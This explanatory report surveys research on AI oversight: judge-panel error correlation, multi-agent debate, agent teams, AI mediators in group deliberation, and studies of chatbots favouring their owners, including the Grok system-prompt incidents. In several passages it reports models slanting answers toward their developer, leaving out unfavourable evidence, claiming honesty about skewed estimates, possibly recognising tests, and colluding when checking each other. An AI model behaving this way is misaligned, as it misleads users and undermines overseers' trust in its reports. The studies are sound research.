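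Researchers can at least measure how debate performs as the gap between judge and debater widens. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success became less likely in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger.

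## Experiments with panels and teams of AI models

Researchers have measured how often AI models make the same mistakes, and therefore how much a panel gains from voting. They have also compared voting with having the models discuss their answers or divide a task among themselves.

### How far models err together

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, on the same four sets of 1,000 questions. In MNLI and SNLI, the models had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each question in these three sets, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. In RewardBench, the models picked the better of two chatbot replies, and the right choice was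 already known.

Kohli measured how often each pair of judges tended to be wrong on the same questions, and used the average correlation to calculate the panel's effective number of votes. Kohli then used a simulation to estimate how accurate the majority would have been if the judges had kept their individual error rates but made their errors independently.

| Questions | Effective votes of nine judges | Majority vote | Best single judge | Majority if errors were independent |
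|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the MNLI questions. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one question. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time.

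Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. On MNLI, the correlation between two judges averaged about 0.44 when they came from the same company and 0.39 when they came from different companies. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

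Ambiguity can't be the main explanation for these shared errors, though some may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. At least 80% of the human labellers agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI questions, so the "correct" answer was often just the most popular one. But even on those 179 questions the panel had only about 2.7 effective votes, and it had fewer still on RewardBench, where the answers didn't depend on a poll.

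Larger comparisons also found shared errors. Kohli cites *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and three co-authors, 2025), which compared more than 350 models. On some benchmarks, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges give higher scores to models that make mistakes similar to their own. If most judges on a panel resemble one of the models being judged, a vote may reinforce their bias instead of correcting it.

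Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Kohli's results are consistent with this. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven companies had 1.9 effective votes, slightly fewer than the 2.1 expected from seven judges with average correlation.

### Panels against their best member

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

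Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively have the knowledge to answer the questions, but that voting can't identify the right answers because the models' errors are correlated. The 98.4% figure is weak evidence that the models have this knowledge. If 15 people who knew no law guessed at random, at least one would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions.

The evidence that the models fail together is much stronger. Their average accuracy was about 75%, and if their errors were independent, a majority of 15 such models would be right about 98% of the time. Models with accuracy as low as 57.7% had the same vote as Gemini. Having 15 votes would have more than made up for these weak models if errors were independent, but with shared errors they could help outvote Gemini when it was right.

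The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models. On Kohli's MNLI questions, the panel was also about 4.5 points more accurate than its average member. In these experiments, a user who knew which model was best would generally have done better using it alone, but the best judge can change with the task. It was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI, although both sets require the same kind of judgment.

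Mixed panels have sometimes beaten strong single judges. Kohli cites a 2024 paper by Pat Verga and colleagues in which panels of smaller, varied models did better than single large judges across six datasets. However, Kohli says the paper compared the panels with the average judge, which is easier to beat than the best. Fortuna and Bertalanič's team of five small models is a clearer success because it beat its best member on numerical estimates.

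Designers can't recover much of the lost accuracy by counting votes differently. Kohli tried weighting judges by their past accuracy and estimating their error patterns from the votes alone. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the actual majority and the prediction for independent judges. Removing a judge sometimes worked better. Leaving one out made the MNLI panel more accurate in six of nine cases, and removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised its accuracy by 1.3 points.

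### Why discussion may add little to a vote

Models could also correct each other through discussion. In "multi-agent debate", several models answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again. After a few rounds, they usually vote. This is closer to a committee discussion than to a debate before a weaker judge, because there is no separate judge and no model has to defend an assigned side.

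*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that, in a simple model of such a discussion, each participant's chance of being right stays the same on average. It may rise or fall in a particular discussion, but before each round the expected change is zero. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

Suppose each of five models has an urn containing three balls marked with the right answer and two marked with a wrong one. Each model answers by drawing a ball and putting it back, so it is right 60% of the time. A majority of the five is right about 68% of the time. The models then see all five answers, and each model adds one matching ball to its urn for every answer. If all five answers were right, each urn now has eight right balls out of ten, and if none was right, it has three out of ten. Averaged over all possible sets of answers, each model is still right 60%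 of the time on its next draw.

The vote, however, has become slightly worse, and the majority is now right about 67% of the time. This is because the discussion did not make the models any better informed, but reading the same answers made them more likely to be right or wrong together.

The urns reflect only which answers the others gave, so this model leaves out people's usual reason for discussing a question, which is that a good argument can be more persuasive than a bad one. The theorem also assumes that each participant's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of those it listens to. Experiments can test whether real discussions work this way.

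Choi and colleagues tested two small models on seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, medicine and common sense, using five copies of a model at a time. Single copies of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1% accuracy, and a vote among five raised this to 76.9%. When the copies discussed their answers before voting, they scored between 65.5% and 73.8%, depending on the number of rounds and which answers each copy was shown. For Llama3.1-8B, voting without discussion scored 72.4%, and the best form of discussion scored 69.9%.

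Discussion lowered accuracy most in arithmetic. A vote among the Qwen copies was right 99% of the time, but after three rounds in which each copy saw all the others' answers, the final vote was right only 67% of the time. On professional medicine, discussion with Qwen scored one or two points higher than voting. In a smaller test with the larger Qwen2.5-32B, discussion and voting were about equal.

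Some of the lost accuracy came from models abandoning right answers. When the experimenters used the answer key to stop any model from changing a correct answer, Qwen's average accuracy rose to between 82% and 84%. Nobody has an answer key in practice, so they tried letting a model keep its answer if it matched the majority. This raised accuracy after discussion to about 76%, no better than voting before the discussion.

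### Giving better answers more influence

The martingale result depends on right and wrong answers having the same influence. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that discussion does improve accuracy on average if models weight each answer by the confidence stated with it and confident answers are more likely to be right.

In the urn example, suppose models are more confident when they are right, so a right answer adds two balls to each urn and a wrong one adds only one. After one round, each model's average accuracy rises from 60% to about 68%. If the models are more confident when they are wrong, and the weights are reversed, average accuracy falls to about 51%. Sharing confidence can therefore make a discussion worse, and Zhu and colleagues note that language models are often overconfident when they are wrong. To address this, they trained the models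 to state their confidence accurately and to take account of each other's confidence.

They also tried starting discussions with more varied answers, by sampling ten and keeping the five that differed most. This raised the chance that at least one starting answer was right from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 74% to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. According to their theory, variety can improve the starting position but doesn't make each later round any more likely to move towards the truth. The selection also discards how often each answer came up, which is useful information because an answer that comes up eight times in ten is usually more likely to be right than one that comes up once. With varied starting answers alone, discussion scored lower than an ordinary vote on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, for both models.

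With both changes, discussion beat an ordinary vote by about 1.7 points for Qwen and 2.4 for Llama, averaged over six benchmarks. It also beat the vote on the two benchmarks not used in training. On GPQA, which consists of difficult science questions, Llama's score rose from 29.0% to 35.2%. The gains are modest and came from small models that needed extra training, but they show that discussion can improve on a vote.

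Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, consult other models only when the main model assigns low probabilities to the words of its answer, which they treat as a sign of uncertainty. A second model then challenges the answer, and the main model revises it. If the revised answer still seems uncertain, a supporting model and possibly a stronger one help. Yoa and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of full discussions at about 1.3 times the cost of a single model.

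Their theory gives a lower limit on the gain from this method. Suppose the main model has low confidence on 30% of questions, at least one consulted model has the right answer in half of these cases, and seeing that answer raises the main model's accuracy by 40 percentage points. Overall accuracy then rises by at least 6 points (0.3 × 0.5 × 40). This assumes that consultation does no harm when all the consulted models are wrong. But if the models tend to make the same errors, consultation could reinforce the main model's mistake. The method also doesn't correct confidently wrong answers, because it consults other models only when the main model's confidence is low.

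Because the main model always gives the final answer, this arrangement is a single authority with advisers. Its success suggests that some of the benefit of using several models doesn't depend on letting them vote.

### Teams that divide the work

Panels and discussion groups usually answer short questions, but many developers now build teams of agents, which are models that search the web, run programs or take other actions over many steps. An early mistake by such a team can spoil the later work that depends on it, and the agents also have to divide up the work.

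*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents work separately and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. A centralised team has a coordinator that assigns the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents discuss the task until they reach a consensus. A hybrid team has a coordinator but also lets agents talk directly to each other. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and tried to give every arrangement the same computing budget.

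The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, a single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time and a centralised team 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, a single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time and an independent team 17.0%, a relative loss of 70.0%. Every kind of team did at least 39% worse than the single agent on the planning task. Across all tasks and kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%.

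Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read a company's filings while another looks for news about it and a third studies its operations. In the Minecraft task, the steps depend on each other and have to be done in sequence. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the ingredients and craft the object. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see, and a third to craft the object. The messages between them took up computing budget that a single agent could have used for the task.

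| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Error spread, from execution traces | Average reasoning turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| Independent team | 37.0% | 17.2 | 11.4 |
| Decentralised team | 47.7% | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Centralised team | 46.3% | 4.4 | 27.7 |
| Hybrid team | 45.2% | 5.1 | 44.3 |

Kim and colleagues estimated the figures of 4.4 and 17.2 from execution traces, the records of what the agents wrote and did while working. The figures measure how much extra work results from coordination failures, not how many final answers were wrong, so they are weaker evidence for central checking than they appear. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks and centralised teams on 53.7%, a far smaller difference than the fourfold one in error spread. Decentralised teams had more error spread than centralised ones but completed slightly more tasks.

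The comparison with independent teams is also weak evidence about voting, because their members' answers were never put to a vote. It shows that some checking is better than none, whether a coordinator or the other agents do it. But models set to check each other can collude, so one model's approval of another's work is not always independent.

Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict how well a given combination would do. It explained about 37% of the variation in success on combinations left out of the fitting. A much simpler version, based only on the models' general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination added almost nothing. The full model picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations left out, but these came from the same six benchmarks as the combinations used to fit it. It predicted success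 rates much less reliably on a benchmark that was not used in the fitting.

The best-supported finding from these experiments is that teams help less when a single agent already does well, and the benefit tends to disappear once the single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This finding has exceptions. Single agents completed 62.9% of a set of office tasks, yet decentralised teams did 5.6% better. On command-line tasks, where single agents managed only 34.4%, centralised teams did 19.2% worse. The newest models in these experiments date from 2025, and stronger models will pass the 45% mark on more tasks, so developers may see a benefit from teams only on harder tasks.

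In a test on web research, centralised teams that mixed strong and weak models scored on average 12.6 points below teams of only the stronger model. Decentralised mixed teams scored 2 points higher, though Kim and colleagues attribute most of this gain to the stronger members.

A team can be partly centralised and partly decentralised. In *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a system that splits a task into pieces and sends each piece either to a centrally managed group or to a self-organising one. By changing the size of the pieces and the probability of sending them to each group, they created 13 settings between full centralisation and full decentralisation. All the agents used the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B.

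In five of six tests, at least one intermediate setting had a higher average score than both extremes. This is weaker evidence for a mixture than it appears, because there were 13 intermediate settings and only two extremes. If all 15 were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, an intermediate setting would be expected to score highest in about five of six tests. Peng and colleagues ran each setting only two or three times per test, so luck could have affected the averages a lot. No setting was best for every kind of task.

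## Experiments with AI mediators in group decisions

Two people can agree on every fact about 16-year-olds and still disagree about whether they should vote. Questions like this depend on what people want, so there is no ground truth for scoring a method's accuracy. Researchers instead measure whether group members endorse the result and whether their views move closer together. They also check whether minorities have fair weight, for instance in proportion to their numbers, and whether participants accept the process. None of these tests is enough alone. For example, almost everyone would endorse the statement that young people's views matter, but it doesn't help a government decide what to do.

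### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known AI mediator dates from 2024. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. The participants, usually in groups of five, never talk to each other. Each question takes about 15 minutes:

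1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts many candidate group statements, for example 32, from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, based on what that person wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select statements for the group. The participants rank these themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
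5. Each participant privately writes a critique of the winner.
6. The machine uses the critiques to produce revised statements, and the participants vote again. They then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The voting rule stops similar statements from splitting the vote. Suppose six of ten people favour a compromise that appears in two wordings. If only first choices counted, each wording might get three votes and lose to a statement with four.

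In a later assessment, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report that the predicted election contributed more to the high levels of endorsement than any other part, including the drafting. They also warn that the predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, which would in effect miscount their votes.

### Comparison with human mediators

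The 2024 experiments involved 5,734 British adults. To compare the AI mediator with human ones, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. These mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement that the group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

This is a modest lead over people who were not professional mediators. It covers only first drafts, because the human mediators had no critique stage. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the humans' 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

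Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. They were also less likely to think these statements reflected the writer's own opinion. But their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

The critiques improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised version 64–68% of the time, but they might have done so because they had put more work into it. The researchers therefore ran another experiment in which a machine wrote some of the revised statements without the critiques. Participants gave higher rankings to the statements that drew on the critiques.

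### Agreement and minority views

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side of a question. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20, and one that splits four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about 8 points after mediation, which is equivalent to one person joining the majority in one out of every five such groups.

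Agreement didn't change in a comparison experiment where 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator. Mediation therefore brought people closer than reading did, but the experiment didn't test whether it works better than discussion, because participants couldn't reply to each other. Views converged to a similar degree when a human mediator had written the preferred statement, so the benefit may come from giving people a shared text to respond to, whoever writes it.

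To measure the weight minorities received, the researchers used a language model to place each opinion and group statement on a scale between the two sides. If the minority's opinions average 0 and the majority's average 100, a statement at 71 gives the minority a weight of 29%. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and the first statements gave them the same weight. After the critiques, their weight rose to 36%.

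Participants tended to move towards the majority, which grew in 29–32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20–26%. A minority can therefore gain influence over the wording and still lose supporters.

The researchers also held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit didn't change. The participants heard no expert testimony, which citizens' assemblies normally include.

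Every group in the assembly used the same mediator, so a slant in its statements could have shifted members' views in the same direction across all groups. The researchers found no significant link between the slant of the statements a group saw and how its members' views changed. However, this test compares groups, so it could miss a slant common to every group's statements.

### Who decides what is on the ballot

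The Habermas Machine combines distributed verification with a single authority. Many people supply opinions, rank the statements and criticise the winning one, but one AI system writes every statement. Participants can reject a statement but can't submit their own for a vote.

Suppose five people discuss the voting age and two compromises are possible. One would lower it to 16 for local elections only. The other would keep it at 18 and add politics lessons in schools. The group can also decide to issue no statement.

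| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Local elections | Lessons | No statement |
| 2 | Local elections | No statement | Lessons |
| 3 | Lessons | Local elections | No statement |
| 4 | Lessons | Local elections | No statement |
| 5 | Lessons | No statement | Local elections |

Either compromise would beat no statement by four votes to one. If both are on the ballot, the lessons compromise wins by three to two. If the mediator offers only the local-elections compromise, perhaps in several wordings, it wins by four to one. As with the discursive dilemma, the outcome depends on what people vote on, and here leaving out the lessons compromise also makes the group seem more united than it would if both were offered.

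The voting rule can't prevent this, because it only compares statements that the mediator has written. A critique asking for the missing option helps only if the mediator includes that option in the next drafts. According to Tessler and colleagues, the 2024 system prevented exact duplicates but had no special mechanism to make the candidate statements diverse or representative. They suggest that the candidates should reflect the range of opinions in the group, and that participants should be able to see and correct the machine's predictions about them. Letting participants add their own statements to the ballot would limit the mediator's power more directly.

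*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a similar system, in which a mediator drafts statements about proposed laws and AI agents that stand in for real lawmakers rate how well each draft represents their views. The draft with the highest average rating wins, and the mediator uses the feedback to write the next set. The lawmakers' positions stay fixed, so any rise in ratings between rounds comes from better wording or a better compromise.

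### Mediators that shift the outcome

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested AI facilitators in live discussions about real money. They asked 879 people, in groups of three, to divide donations between charities after five minutes of online chat. Groups that agreed more had more influence over how $7,200 was spent. In the larger of two experiments, each group had one discussion without AI, one with an AI facilitator that summarised what people said, and one with an AI facilitator that stepped in when, for example, people agreed without giving reasons.

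The AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement. Groups typically scored about 91 out of 100 for agreement after their first discussion, which left little room for improvement. Most participants still preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made sure everyone was heard. The chat records don't support this, since differences in how often group members spoke were about the same with and without AI.

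The facilitators also changed where the money went. The Global Fund for Women's share was 3.8 percentage points lower with the summarising facilitator and 5.5 points lower with the other one. Each group divided its money among three charities, so 5.5 points is about a sixth of an average share. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs to be replicated. The chats suggest that the facilitators made unusual proposals seem more important by repeating them. If so, a mediator can shift a decision without having a view about it.

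A mediator's own leanings may matter too. In an experiment reported in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), language models improved people's posts on divisive topics and shifted the opinions expressed, despite instructions to preserve the meaning. The shifts tended to match the views the models gave when asked directly, with a moderate correlation of 0.41. The shift in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed as the experimenters gave the model a more conservative prefix, so whoever writes a mediator's instructions may be able to choose its slant.

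AI can help people word their messages without changing their opinions. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in each divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but neither changed position on the policy they discussed. The person using the assistant could edit or ignore every suggestion, whereas a member of a group has less control over a shared statement because others also vote on it.

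### Reaching more people

The strongest reason to use AI mediators is that human mediators can serve only small groups. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that AI makes structured discussion possible among tens of thousands of people instead of dozens. He also thinks democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern it.

The 2024 experiments tested groups of no more than five. A statement that has to satisfy thousands of people might have little substance, and nobody could easily check whether the mediator had invented some of the opinions behind it. Tessler and colleagues propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The mediator would write a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and then one for all ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level.

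This makes checking easier but could distort the result. If each level adopted its majority's view, a position could win with the support of only 216 people out of 1,000, six at each of six tables in each of six clusters. A mediator that gives minorities proportional weight should reduce this risk, though errors at one level could carry over to the next.

People's time is another limit. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. It addresses this by giving each person an AI representative that deliberates for them. This saves time, but AI systems then supply the opinions as well as the statements, so any check by the people themselves becomes more important.

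Local governments have begun trials. *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, by the British think tank Demos, describes its €1 million project with two English councils and other partners. More than 1,200 residents of Camden, in London, took part in the first phase by answering a question about adult social care. That is far more people than a typical citizens' assembly could hold, but answering one question takes much less effort than deliberating. In Kirklees, in the north of England, researchers gave AI a smaller role. According to the University of Leeds' *Report for Kirklees Council* (2026), they built an assistant with knowledge of local climate solutions to test whether it helped residents write better policy proposals.

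### Whether agreement is the right goal

Some critics think the Habermas Machine pursues the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that Habermas himself never wanted deliberation organised around reaching consensus. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the design overvalues agreement and reduces people to writing and rating opinions in private. He adds that a language model also drafted the questions, which the researchers screened for offensive or extreme topics, so the participants controlled neither the agenda nor the candidate answers.

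Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. The defence is reasonable, but it makes endorsement harder to interpret, because a participant who approves of a statement may share its view, think it describes the group accurately, or just like how it is written.

In *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*, Spang and Coeckelbergh argue that a mediator should consider how much each person stands to gain or lose, rather than count everyone equally. For example, closing a bus route matters more to someone without a car, but a ranking shows only the order of that person's preferences, not how strong they are. Asking people how strongly they feel would capture the difference, but it would also reward exaggeration.

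People are more likely to exaggerate when real power is at stake. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that deliberative approaches tend to ignore the organised factions that compete for political power. The Habermas Machine relies on people stating their opinions sincerely, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that some people might learn to manipulate it through repeated use. A party or campaign group could also coach its supporters on what to write. Participants in the 2024 experiments had little reason to manipulate it, because their statements didn't decide any policy.

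People may also accept a mediator's statement for the wrong reasons. In a response to the 2024 experiments, summarised in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggest that participants may trust the system because they misunderstand design choices such as its ranking method. Researchers could test part of this by showing people the same statement with different descriptions of how it was produced.

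*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. If sceptics stay away, approval among participants will overstate how acceptable the process is to the public, and the group statement will leave out the sceptics' views.

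## Tests of whether an AI's answers favour its owner

A company that runs a popular chatbot could use it to protect its own reputation. Users would struggle to notice, because one mild answer about a scandal doesn't prove bias, and there is no objective measure of how badly a scandal reflects on a company. Researchers therefore compare a model's answers about its owner with its answers about other companies.

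### Bad news about the owner

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies, mostly from the New York Times and from links on the technology forum Hacker News. They asked 21 models, three from each company, to discuss the stories, using 25 prompts that included requests for a summary and questions about whether the story was accurate or was a reason to boycott the company. A model from one of the seven companies then graded how favourable each answer was, from 1 to 5, without being told which company's model had written it.

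A model's average grades alone can't reveal favouritism, because some companies' scandals are worse than others. The partiality score therefore compares them with the grades given by other companies' models. For example, suppose that on a scale from 0 to 1, other companies' models average 0.40 on stories about xAI, Musk's AI company, and 0.50 on the rest, while xAI's models average 0.55 on stories about xAI and 0.50 on the rest. xAI's models grade stories about xAI 0.05 more favourably than the rest, and other companies' models grade them 0.10 less favourably, so the partiality score of xAI's models is 0.15. A score of 1 would mean that a company's models were always entirely favourable about their owner and entirely unfavourable about everyone else, and −1 would mean the reverse.

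| Company | Partiality of its models | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The evidence of partiality is strong for the first four companies, while the results for the other three are consistent with no partiality. xAI's score amounts to about 0.6 points on the five-point scale. Grok 4.3 gave one of the most favourable answers after reading a blog post about Grok consulting Musk's posts before answering questions on Israel and Gaza. When asked how the user should treat xAI differently, it said no changes were needed and praised the company's transparency.

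The intervals are narrow because the models gave thousands of answers, but there were no more than 15 stories about DeepSeek and 12 about Alibaba, so other stories might give different results. A high score could also mean that rivals' models are unusually harsh on the company. For xAI, models from six companies would have to share that bias. This is less likely than a bias in xAI's own models, but possible, since models often make the same mistakes.

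Part of Anthropic's score may come from its models suspecting that the stories were fabricated. A keyword search found signs of this suspicion in 22% of their answers about Anthropic and 9% of their answers about other companies. Models often doubt reports of events that happened after their training, but adjusting for this barely changed any company's score. Two Claude models, unlike any other model, also sometimes told the user that Anthropic had made them and that their analysis deserved extra scepticism.

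For all four companies whose models showed clear partiality, the newest model had the lowest score or tied for the lowest. Developers may be reducing the bias, or newer models may be better at recognising a test. Most of the differences between models from the same company were also small enough to be due to chance.

### Changing only the company's name

Finke and Casper had to adjust for differences between news stories. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by changing only the company named in the question. In one test, a user considering investing in an AI company asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to pop within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic than when it was a competitor. GPT models showed no bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave slightly higher probabilities when the company was Google.

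A model might reasonably read the question as partly about whether that company would survive a crash. Another test ruled out this explanation. The user shared a post arguing that language models would not lead to artificial general intelligence, and asked how likely it was that any company would use them to build it. The post tagged one company, which should not have affected the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still favoured Anthropic, and Gemini again leaned slightly against Google.

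Bias can also affect which evidence a user sees. Betley and colleagues tested this with a user choosing between an interesting job and a duller, better-paid one at another AI company. The user asked only for relevant research papers with short summaries. One well-known paper argues that employees can reshape their jobs to make them more meaningful, which makes the duller job look better. Claude Fable 5 mentioned it in 50% of its responses when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. It also described the paper as more supportive of moving when the offer was from Anthropic. Every paper listed could be real and relevant, so checking the references wouldn't expose the bias.

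GPT models favoured their owner in at least one test. In a grading task, coding agents had to pick the best of four answers, all written by the same model but labelled as the work of different models. OpenAI's agent favoured answers labelled as OpenAI's on one of two sets of questions, and Anthropic's agent favoured answers labelled as Anthropic's on both. Telling the agents to read only the questions and answers removed the bias.

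These results don't show that Claude is more biased than its competitors overall. Betley and colleagues developed most of the tests on Claude models, so they were more likely to keep questions on which Claude showed a bias. The effects on the company questions were often small. A neutral result is also hard to interpret, because a model may have no preference for its owner, or may have one and keep it out of its answers.

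Claude's responses often mentioned a conflict of interest when discussing an investment in Anthropic, but rarely acknowledged that it had affected the estimate. In the job test, about 55% of Claude Fable 5's responses mentioned a possible conflict when the offer came from Anthropic. The other models' responses almost never did.

### Designed, learned or a side effect

A company might deliberately train its model to protect the company's interests. It might also bias the model by accident, for example by training it on employees' writing, which is probably favourable to the company. Finke and Casper add that a model might develop its own goal of protecting its developer. Their test can't distinguish between these explanations, because each would produce the same favourable answers.

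Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, asks Claude to be careful that its actions don't harm Anthropic's reputation, but also not to privilege Anthropic's interests when deciding how to help users. Betley and colleagues conclude that Claude's bias is probably an unintended failure to balance these aims. They suggest that giving a model broad values may make it more likely to favour its owner than giving it rules about whose instructions to follow. OpenAI's guidelines, which rely more on such rules, also forbid its models from treating the company's revenue as a goal in itself.

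That would fit the GPT models' neutrality on the investment question, but it doesn't explain why Finke and Casper found slight partiality in OpenAI's models. They asked the models about scandals, where a model might learn to be defensive, while the investment question required a forecast.

Another test by Betley and colleagues supports the idea that such bias can be a side effect. They asked models to estimate quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that an estimate on one side of a threshold would lead to a donation to a good cause, and one on the other side to a bad cause. A model that ignored the donation would land on the good side half the time, but Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time. Claude often insisted in its written reasoning that its estimate was honest. No company has an obvious commercial reason to want these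 estimates skewed, so a model's general values can apparently distort its answers without anyone intending it.

To find the cause of an owner's advantage, researchers would have to compare a model before and after each stage of training, and with and without the company's instructions. Usually only the owner can make these comparisons. Finke and Casper accessed the models through a service for software developers, so their results may not reflect instructions that a company adds only in its own app.

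### When Grok's instructions changed

Such instructions form a system prompt, which a company gives the model along with each user's question. Editing it is much quicker than retraining the model and can change the answers everyone receives. In 2025, xAI acknowledged three episodes in which changes to the instructions had altered Grok's public answers.

In February, Grok's system prompt told it to exclude sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Finke and Casper cite a statement by Igor Babuschkin, xAI's head of engineering, confirming the change. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI blamed an unauthorised modification. Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of an instruction that protected the owner, regardless of who wrote it.

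On 14 May, Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated the company's policies. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* reports that xAI didn't reveal who made the change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

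In July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories. xAI said, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, that a software update had accidentally restored old instructions for 16 hours. These made Grok echo X users' posts, including extremist ones. One instruction described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The software developer Simon Willison pointed out on his weblog that this text was missing from the prompt history xAI had published. So although xAI had promised openness in May, it had not given outsiders a complete record of Grok's instructions.

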